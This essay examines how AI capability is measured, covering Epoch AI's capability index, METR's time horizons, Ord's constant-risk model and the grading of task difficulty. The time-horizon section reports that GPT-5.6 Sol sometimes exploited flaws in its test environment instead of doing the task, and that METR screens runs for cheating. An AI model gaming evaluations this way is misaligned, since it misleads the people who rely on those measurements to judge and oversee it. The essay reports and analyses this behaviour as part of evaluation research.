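Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's current scale. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

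Two models can be compared through a third even if they have never taken the same test. Suppose model H took only test 1, model K took only test 2, and model J took both, and that both tests have a slope of 1.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model H | 50% | – |
| Model J | 88% | 27% |
| Model K | – | 73% |

On the logistic curve, the step from 50% to 88% is two units, so J is two units more capable than H. The step from 27% to 73% is also two units, so K is two units more capable than J and four more than H.

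This calculation depends on knowing the slopes. If test 2 had a slope of 2, the same scores would put K only one unit above J and three above H. One shared model is not enough to find the slope, but if two models had taken both tests, we could work out how much steeper one test is than the other by comparing the gap between the models on each. Real scores are noisy, so the method needs many shared models.

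### What the Rosetta Stone study found

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent setup, and others came from outside sources that often ran different models in different ways. The researchers then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing all the scores.

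Many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fit the benchmark scores equally well. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the fit, nor does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, and they gave WinoGrande, a test of everyday language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 had 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 2.65. The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

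One number per model predicted scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. This fits Desai and colleagues' finding that most capability benchmarks rank models in similar ways. But some errors had a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models often did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension, named "Claudiness," that combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

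The trend was also fairly stable. Ho and colleagues re-estimated it 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The median rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also looked for signs that companies train their models to do well on the tests they advertise. Models did only 0.12 units better on benchmarks that companies had reported than on others, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

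Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the scale inherits every fault of the benchmarks, including wrong answer keys and a bias towards mathematics and reasoning. They suspect that it overstates the difficulty of the newest tests, because hardly any model has done well on them yet. The scale also weights questions according to how they are grouped into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, its questions would count twice as much. Using results on individual questions would avoid this, but only total scores are available for many benchmarks.

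Epoch AI has since developed the method into a regularly updated index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it switched in November 2026 to a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. The index reports the average of that range and a 90% interval. A model now qualifies if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores closer to 0% or 100% provide little information. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

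The current scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so GPT-5's score is 15% higher. In the Rosetta Stone study, GPT-5's score was 46% higher than that of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The percentages differ mainly because the two scales, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, have different zeros. Epoch AI accepts that an index value is meaningful only when compared with other values. The assumed curve and the slopes determine whether those comparisons support claims about the size of a gap.

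### The assumed curve sets the intervals

Suppose a model's score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 88% one year and from 88% to 99% the next. The table shows how far the model moved each year under three possible link functions. Each row uses different units, so only the last column can be compared between rows.

| Link function | 50% to 88% | 88% to 99% | Second step ÷ first step |
|---|---|---|---|
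| Logistic curve | 1.99 | 2.60 | 1.31 |
| Normal curve | 1.17 | 1.15 | 0.98 |
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

For the same scores, progress sped up under the logistic curve, stayed about the same under the normal curve, and slowed to less than a third of its earlier rate under the straight line.

In chess, there was enough data to determine which curve was right. Rating systems once used the normal curve, but weak players beat strong ones more often than it predicted, and the logistic curve matched these upsets better. AI benchmarks offer much less evidence near the ends of the range, where the curves differ most. When Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with the straight line, the logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line for 86.8%.

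Lewis, otherwise a critic of the index, considers this a minor problem. A different curve would change the gaps between neighbouring models, but the graph of progress over several years would look much the same. As evidence, Lewis replaced the index values with ranks and found a correlation of about 0.97 between the two. This supports the general direction of the trend, but it also means that the estimated gaps between models have little effect on the graph's shape. Ranks are a poor measure of progress because they depend on how often companies release models. A company that released 100 small upgrades instead of one large one would appear to have made 100 steps.

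### Why equal slopes matter

The Rasch model has no slope in its formula because it assumes that every question discriminates equally well. This is why G had twice F's odds on all three questions. Success rates that followed the model exactly would also meet the conditions of additive conjoint measurement, in which ability and easiness add. The logistic curve would then be a finding about the data rather than an assumption, and ability would have an interval scale on which equal steps multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor.

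Unequal slopes remove this support. Suppose question u has difficulty 0 and slope 1, while question v has difficulty 1 and slope 3:

| | Question u | Question v |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model (ability 0) | 50% | 5% |
| Strong model (ability 2) | 88% | 95% |

Question v is harder than u for the weak model but easier for the strong one, so no single pair of easiness values can order the questions correctly for both models. The gap between the models also depends on the question, because the strong model's odds of a correct answer are about 7 times the weak one's on u and about 400 times on v.

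Benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate models, so the index needs a slope for each one. It can still place models at definite distances from each other, but only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same logistic shape, shifted or stretched. Under that assumption, a rise from 50% to 73% on any benchmark takes as much added capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis doubts that this is true of every benchmark.

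Mokken scaling, named after the political scientist Robert Mokken, drops the assumption and requires only that a more capable model never has a lower expected score on any benchmark. Suppose that three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3. We could change these to 1, 2 and 10 and stretch each benchmark's curve of expected score against capability so that every model's expected score stayed the same. No test result could show which set of numbers was correct, so the method can only put the models in order.

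Researchers can therefore get a proper interval scale by selecting tests with nearly equal slopes, but it would measure the log-odds of correctly answering those kinds of question. Lewis points out that this need not match what people mean by, for example, being good at mathematics. Alternatively, researchers can use any tests they like and get only a ranking. The index lies between these options, since it uses varied tests but has intervals that depend on the shape of the curve.

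Lewis also recounts a puzzle that Michell raised about such scales. If questions discriminated perfectly, solvers above a certain ability would always succeed and those below it would always fail, so the answers would reveal only the order of the solvers. It seems odd that imperfect questions should yield intervals when perfect ones don't. One possible answer is that a success rate of 70% carries more information than a simple pass, but this works only if the variation comes from the solver's ability and not from faults in the test.

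### Is the index linear in capability?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the scale is linear, and that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The *FAQ* adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index.

Part of this claim follows from the formula. On any one benchmark, a gain of 10 points on the scale multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by the same factor wherever the model started. But the factor is about eight on ARC-AGI and a little over two on WeirdML, and it is constant only to the extent that the logistic curve fits the data. The formula also doesn't show that equal multiplications are equally impressive, or that they represent equal amounts of capability in any wider sense.

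The Rosetta Stone study's capability scale does not always match people's impressions. With some sparse older data included, an early version of GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the step before it, although many people had found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had grown used to the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the estimates for older models were unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the intervals come from the modelling assumptions and were never likely to match anyone's sense of progress. People's impressions could be wrong, but then they cannot be used to show that the scale is linear.

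### Did AI speed up in 2024?

The spacing of the scale matters most when people ask whether progress is getting faster. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best models' capabilities over time, using a computer to find where the lines should meet. In April 2024, the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, making it 1.95 times as steep. This was just below the doubling they had decided to count as an acceleration. When they tried the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

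Lewis offers another explanation for the change. People design benchmarks to distinguish between current and upcoming models, so the tests change along with the models. In 2024 companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Around the same time, researchers published many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. If these tests suit the new models and now carry more weight in the index, the index could rise faster even if no skill improved faster than before.

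Suppose that models gain one unit of knowledge and three units of reasoning every year. An index that weights knowledge at 80% and reasoning at 20% rises by 1.4 units a year. If new benchmarks reverse the weights, the index rises by 2.6 units a year. Progress then appears to speed up by a factor of almost 1.9, even though the models are improving at the same pace as before.

Epoch's formula is meant to account for changes in the tests by estimating a difficulty and a slope for each one. But it has only one dimension of capability, so it cannot represent a shift from one skill to another. It also assumes that all the benchmarks share the same curve. The tests did change over the period in question. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, or about twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that keeps the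 slopes small.

Lewis acknowledges that the steeper slopes do not prove the acceleration was an illusion. The newer tests may distinguish better between models, and the formula may have corrected for that properly. Most of the data also come from recent models, so older, easier benchmarks may have shallow slopes because nearly all their scores are close to the maximum. Lewis did not try fitting the index separately to older and newer benchmarks, reasoning that each set would have too little data.

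*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) tested several kinds of trend on the index and three other measures by checking how well each trend predicted later models' results. Progress sped up on the index, on a separate mathematics index, and on the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For these three, the best description was one straight line for non-reasoning models and another for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

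Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained them for. WeirdML also has just a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change might be hard to see. Lewis thinks the same result supports the rival explanation, because WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope, so no new benchmarks could have tilted it towards reasoning. Lewis also suspects that the other two series changed their mix of tests in much the same way as the index. For example, only one of the benchmarks in the mathematics index predates 2024, and its slope is 30% to 40% lower than the newer ones' slopes.

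The agreement between three series makes it unlikely that the acceleration is just a quirk of how Epoch AI fits the index. This agreement is weaker evidence about general capability, because all three series depend heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks where a computer cannot easily check the answer. Both explanations could also be partly right. If models improved faster at reasoning while test designers gave reasoning more weight, the index would exaggerate a real change. A better test would give old and new models the same varied set of tasks under the same conditions.

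### Dependence on the other models

Voudouris and colleagues object that item response models fitted only to performance data can make a system's estimated capability depend on which other systems were tested, even though its actual capability cannot. In these models, a question's difficulty reflects how many of the tested systems failed it, so adding stronger systems or removing weaker ones may change the estimates for all the rest. The researchers consider this a particular risk for AI because there are few systems to test and many are closely related.

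If the Rasch model fitted perfectly, we could work out from F's and G's answers alone that G has twice F's odds. But benchmarks have different slopes and models have different strengths, so the index estimates depend on the whole collection of results. Epoch AI says that a model's value may shift slightly when new data arrive, even if its own scores have not changed.

Fixing two models' scores at 130 and 150 can also cause this. Suppose the first fit puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0, GPT-5 at 2 and a newer model at 3. On the index, these become 130, 150 and 160. If later benchmark results raise the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.5 and leave the other two unchanged, GPT-5 stays at 150 by definition and the newer model falls to 154. Water's triple point can serve as a reference because its temperature does not depend on what else is in the laboratory, whereas the positions of the index's two reference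 models are estimated from the shared data.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. Anthropic has made its own version of the index, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, scores on Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with the public ones because too few results link the two sets of tests. Even though both versions use the same method, a score of 155 has to come with the name of the index that produced it.

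Voudouris and colleagues also object that this kind of difficulty is circular. A benchmark counts as difficult because models fail it, and models count as less capable because they fail difficult benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but one involves writing code and the other solving visual puzzles. Nobody can tell from that number what makes either of them hard, and anyone who wanted to write a new test with a difficulty of 160 would have to try questions on models and see what happened. Like a plain percentage, the index is therefore little help in predicting results on an unfamiliar kind of task.

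### What the index is good for

The index is still useful for summarising benchmark results. It can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and it can track progress for longer than most single benchmarks. It also helps identify specialised models, because a model that does much better on one benchmark than its overall value predicts is probably unusually good at that kind of work. These uses depend more on the approximate order of the models than on the exact distances between them. However, a 2026 price index for AI also relies on the distances, because it uses the ECI to adjust prices for quality.

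The index is less helpful for learning what a model can do. When Epoch AI launched it, staff noted that it had no human baseline and no value corresponding to artificial general intelligence. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

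Ho and colleagues tried to make the scale easier to interpret by relating it to METR's time horizons, which describe what a model can do by how long the tasks take people. A straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon accounted for 85% of the variation. On that line, an extra 0.55 units of capability, about a year's progress, corresponds to a time horizon between seven and eight times as long. For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median share of variation accounted for was 62%.

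## Is human working time a natural unit for tasks?

Minutes have a true zero and meaningful ratios, and a minute is as long in mathematics as in programming. METR uses them to measure AI models by their time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), partly because no single benchmark could compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. The AI's own working time doesn't affect the measure, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

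### From timing people to a horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite contains 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions and a program that marks the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures a task's length by paying professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, METR treats it as a two-hour task.

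Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically collects about four human attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then gives a model the tools it needs, runs it six times on each task and checks the runs for cheating. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

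ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, h is the model's 50% horizon, and the slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic ability model that measures difficulty by the logarithm of human time instead of estimating it from AI models' failures. METR fits each model's curve separately, so adding a new model does not change the earlier models' horizons, although it can change earlier scores on Epoch AI's index.

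METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope on the original tasks at roughly 0.6. If a model has that slope and a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, the natural logarithm of its odds on a 120-minute task is −0.6, which gives it a 35% chance of success. An 80% chance requires odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the model's 80% horizon is 2.3 halvings below an hour, or about 12 minutes.

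A model with an even chance of success at a given task length can still succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. GPT-5's horizon, the length at which its chance is even, is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

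### Models that outrun the tasks

In January 2026, the median forecast of Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best models were solving most of METR's tasks, and the suite had few long tasks left that could distinguish between the models.

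The lengths of those long tasks are also uncertain, because only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times when METR (2026) released the 1.1 suite. The results have become more sensitive to the statistical model. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

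The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how unreliable time horizons can be. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment instead of doing the task, and METR (2026) found that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated those runs. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A summary by Tabbit gives an interval of 5 to 40 hours for the 11.3-hour estimate and lists a third estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

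In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

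The models did worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a METR researcher can design a useful evaluation in less than a week, the task's length would not have predicted the failure.

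Extending the scale to longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. If four people attempt a 40-hour task, they spend up to 160 hours to measure the length of one task. A month-long task would take about four times as much work.

### Whose minutes?

No single working time fits a task, because a beginner needs longer than an expert. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than its paid testers at tasks drawn from work on METR's code. The testers lacked the engineers' knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

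This dependence need not affect ratios. If every tester had taken twice as long, every task length and every horizon would have doubled, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would have stayed the same. A ratio scale allows this kind of change of unit. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the human timings matter. Shifting all of them by the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

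The ratio between two tasks' times changes if the gap between testers depends on the task. Suppose a beginner needs 20 minutes for an easy task and 800 for a hard one, while an expert needs 10 and 100. If a model's horizon rises from the easy task to the hard one, it grows 40-fold in the beginner's minutes but only 10-fold in the expert's. A similar distortion would arise if stronger testers had worked on METR's harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

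Changing the tasks can also change the ratios between models' horizons. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the horizons of seven models on METR's 1.0 and 1.1 suites. The logarithm of the horizon rose 1.206 times as fast on the new suite as on the old one (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so when the horizon doubled on the old suite, it was multiplied by about 2.3 on the new one. If the suites had differed only in their unit, a doubling on one would have been a doubling on the other. Seven models are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

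For some kinds of work, human time hardly predicts AI success. METR considers a horizon meaningless when, for most models, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found this problem in video-understanding tasks. In other fields, METR found exponential trends like the one in software, but with different horizons. It expects horizons to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

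### Does doubling the horizon double the capability?

The ratio of two horizons is a ratio of task lengths, just as the ratio of two octane numbers is a ratio of isooctane percentages. It is a ratio of capabilities only if capability is proportional to the horizon.

METR's estimates make that hard to believe. In this table, each gain is over the model in the row above:

| Model | 50% horizon | Minutes gained | Doublings gained |
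|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 133 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes | 156 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 426 | 1.3 |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to minutes of human working time, the gain between the two models would have been larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Adding a constant to the scale or changing its unit would not alter which gain is larger.

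Noise may exaggerate this example. If we treat Opus 4.5's estimate as exact, Opus 4.6's confidence interval is consistent with anything from a 9% increase to a more than 13-fold increase. The 80% horizon rose by only about 40% between the two models. But any quantity that keeps doubling will produce such comparisons, because each doubling adds as much as the total before it.

If we instead count doublings of working time, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about a fifth as large as the step from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, which is easier to accept. But exponential growth becomes a straight line on this logarithmic scale, so the choice of scale determines whether AI progress looks steady or explosive. Thomson faced a similar choice, since his 1848 temperature scale was a logarithm of his 1854 one.

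The share of METR's tasks that a model solves supports the picture of steadier progress. It rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, by about six percentage points per doubling. The mix of tasks can produce this relationship. If a suite's tasks are spread evenly over 17 doublings of length, from one second to about 36 hours, and a model solves everything up to its horizon, each doubling of the horizon adds one seventeenth of the tasks, or about six points. If scores on that suite rise by six points every four months, the horizon doubles every four months.

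Psychologists often model the logarithm of the time a person needs for a task as the task's difficulty minus the person's ability. Under this model, each equal step in difficulty multiplies the working time by the same factor. If AI models master one more step of difficulty every four months, their time horizon will grow exponentially even though their improvement is steady. The exponential trend would then reflect how human working time grows with difficulty, and would not show whether AI progress is speeding up.

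Defenders of the horizon can reply that METR timed people independently of the AI models, and nothing guaranteed that AI success would fall steadily with the logarithm of those times. METR also found that exponential growth fitted the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute this growth, since release dates play no part in calculating a horizon. But none of this shows that capability is proportional to minutes rather than to their logarithm, because the same successes and failures are compatible with either.

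Nguyen and Fithian tested a weaker claim, that every doubling of the horizon is equally hard for AI. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and log time with a flexible curve estimated from the results. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures they used.

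They also estimated each AI's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the values on METR's chart, and closer to those values than the corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore show a latent ability, much as Epoch AI's index does, with minutes as labels on its axis.

METR's fitted curves can also lower a model's score when the model does better, which a measure of capability should not do. Opus 4.6 failed some of the shortest tasks. If we change those failures to successes and fit the curve again, its 50% horizon falls by about 25%, because the new curve drops more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Giving all models the same slope largely avoids this, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it also improved predictions on all but one of their measures. However, it gives up some population-independence, because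 each model's horizon then depends slightly on the other models in the fit.

### Does working time track economic value?

Employers pay for labour by the hour, so minutes of work, unlike benchmark points, are linked to economic value. A model that can do longer tasks could take over more paid work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the horizon to estimate how fast the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform is growing. The calculation assumes that the lengths of research tasks have a Pareto tail, meaning that the share of tasks longer than t falls as a power of t.

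Suppose the share of tasks that take humans longer than t is proportional to 1/√t, and that 40% of tasks are longer than the current horizon. Doubling the horizon cuts that share to 28%, bringing 12% of all tasks within reach. Doubling it again cuts the share to 20%, which adds only 8%. Each doubling adds a smaller share of tasks than the one before, even though it adds twice as many minutes to the horizon. This result depends on the assumed distribution of task lengths. Tadepalli also notes that the underlying level of technology "has no natural units".

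Paid hours and horizons also add up differently. METR does not consider 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems to be a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at once, but an employer would still pay for 1,000 hours of work. A model with a one-hour horizon could be worth a great deal to a company with many short tasks and very little to one with a single long project.

METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that a program cannot score. AI agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

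Data from AI companies support this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons on in-house work at OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates for matching models, both at 80% success. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the estimates from scores on Epoch AI's index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Even so, gaps this large make it unsafe to treat a horizon on METR's tasks as the number of hours an employer could save.

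### Adding tasks end to end

Working times can be added. A 20-minute job followed by a 40-minute job takes an hour, just as the lengths of two rods add when they are laid end to end. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model in which the demands of tasks on an AI add up in the same way.

Suppose that an AI has the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, and that the risks in different minutes are independent. To complete the task, it has to get through every minute. If it has a 50% chance of getting through h minutes, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is

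S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Ord calls h the AI's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. An AI with a half-life of 60 minutes has a risk of about 1.15% per minute. Its success rate is 50% at 60 minutes, 25% at 120 and 12.5% at 180. To find the 80% horizon, we set S(t) to 0.8 and solve for t:

t = 60 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 19 minutes

The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of just 52 seconds.

Independent chances multiply, so their logarithms add. For two tasks done in sequence, where both must succeed,

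−log₂ S(t₁ + t₂) = t₁/h + t₂/h

The quantity −log₂ S is a task's demand in half-lives. For the AI in the example, a 20-minute task has a demand of 1/3 and a success rate of 79%. A 40-minute task has a demand of 2/3 and a success rate of 63%. Completing both tasks has a demand of 1 and a success rate of 50%, which is 79% of 63%.

This rule adds up the demands that tasks place on one AI, but it does not show how to combine the capabilities of two AIs. It would still give a ratio of half-lives a definite meaning. An AI with a half-life of 120 minutes has half the first AI's risk of failure per minute, since the first AI's half-life is 60 minutes. Its chance of completing any task therefore equals the first AI's chance of completing a task half as long. If the first AI completes a task 25% of the time, the second completes it 50% of the time.

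### Constant risk against the logistic curve

Ord found that this simple model fitted METR's early results well. The logistic curve has a second adjustable number, its slope, so it can fall more gently. The table compares the two for an AI with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, using METR's average slope of 0.6 for the logistic curve:

| Task length | Constant risk | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% |
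| 30 minutes | 71% | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 120 minutes | 25% | 35% |
| 240 minutes | 6% | 23% |
| 480 minutes | 0.4% | 14% |

The logistic and constant-risk curves are fairly close for tasks of up to an hour but far apart for long tasks. In an early version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 50% horizons were roughly five times as long as the 80% horizons. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 gives that ratio, while constant risk always gives a ratio of 3.1. Success therefore falls more slowly with task length than Ord's constant-risk model implies.

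The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is also a problem for constant risk. If risk were constant, an AI with a half-life of 15 minutes would succeed on 91% of two-minute tasks and 25% of 30-minute tasks. But in METR's suite, two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally difficult for AI on average, so an extra minute of human work does not always add the same risk.

One reason for the slow decline may be that tasks of the same length differ in how well they suit the AI. Suppose the AI has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks of each length and 240 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate would be 55% on 60-minute tasks, 38% on 120-minute tasks and 25% on 240-minute tasks. A single half-life that matched the 55% would predict 30% at 120 minutes and 9% at 240 minutes. So results on the whole suite could depart from constant risk even if each kind of task follows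 it.

METR's repeated runs show that tasks differ in this way. If each run on a task near an AI's horizon were an independent coin toss, all six runs would have the same result only about 3% of the time, but GPT-5's runs had the same result on about two-thirds of such tasks. Across the whole data set, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same result in 83% of sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the AI and the task's length.

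### What breaks the sum

Shared causes of failure make a long task easier than the sum of its parts implies. Suppose a task has two parts that both use the same software library. In half of these tasks the AI knows the library and succeeds on each part 90% of the time, and in the other half it doesn't and succeeds on each part 10% of the time. Its average success rate on each part is 50%, so each part has a demand of one half-life. It completes both parts 41% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because success on the first part usually means it knows the library. The combined demand is therefore 1.3 half-lives instead of 2.

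Error recovery matters even more on long tasks. An AI that makes a fatal mistake in 10% of steps has a 35% chance of getting through ten steps. If it repairs four out of five mistakes before moving on, only 2% of steps fail and its chance rises to 82%. The sum still works in this case if we measure each step after the repairs. It fails when a later step reveals an earlier mistake, because the chance of completing the early step then depends on what comes after it. Mistakes can also make later steps harder. A poor choice of database on the first day may break a program only when someone adds a feature on the fifth.

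Long projects have many such connections. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Ord's addition rule would suit a chain of unrelated problems much better, but METR excludes tasks that split easily into independent pieces. To test the rule, researchers would have to run an AI on the separate parts and on the joined task, and compare the demands.

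## Can task difficulty be graded without looking at which models fail?

METR's task lengths do not depend on which AI models fail, but an hour of legal research and an hour of geometry get the same grade, even if a model does much worse on one than the other. A more detailed approach grades each task on several demands, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires. If those grades come from the task itself, testers can measure how much of each demand a model can handle and predict its results on tasks it has never attempted.

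### Capability as a disposition

To measure how fragile a glass is, an engineer finds the force at which it breaks. Voudouris and colleagues want to measure capability in the same way, and write the quantity to be measured as

p(v | π, θ)

This is the probability of a behaviour v, given the features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. For the glass, v is breaking, π is the force, and θ includes the material and thickness. For an AI system, v might be giving a correct answer and π the features that make a question demanding. The tester keeps the system the same, varies π and records how often v happens, without needing to understand how the system works inside.

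Varying the features is the last of four steps. The tester first has to define what is being tested, such as a model alone or a model with its tools and safety filters. The tester then has to propose which features matter and measure them before any testing, so that difficulty is not inferred from failures.

Their illustration is arithmetic. Success might depend on the number of steps in a calculation, the number of digits and how much carrying is involved, all of which a tester can count in advance. Here are invented results for two models on equal numbers of four types of problem:

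| | Few steps, short numbers | Few steps, long numbers | Many steps, short numbers | Many steps, long numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model L | 95% | 90% | 40% | 35% | 65% |
| Model M | 95% | 40% | 90% | 35% | 65% |

A benchmark would give both models 65%. The separate results show that L has trouble with many steps and M with long numbers, so M is the better choice for adding up a long column of small numbers. A tester could also report the largest number of steps each model handles reliably, which expresses capability in units of the task.

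Voudouris and colleagues hope to extend such curves to tasks that are too dangerous to test. Engineers can estimate a material's strength without loading it until it fails, and testers might use harmless chemistry problems to estimate whether a model could design a weapon. This works only if the same features determine success on both kinds of task, and testers would need evidence that they do.

The difficulty of arithmetic problems is easy to grade because their digits and steps can be counted. Most tasks have no such obvious features, so a general method needs another way to grade them.

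### Eighteen demands for every question

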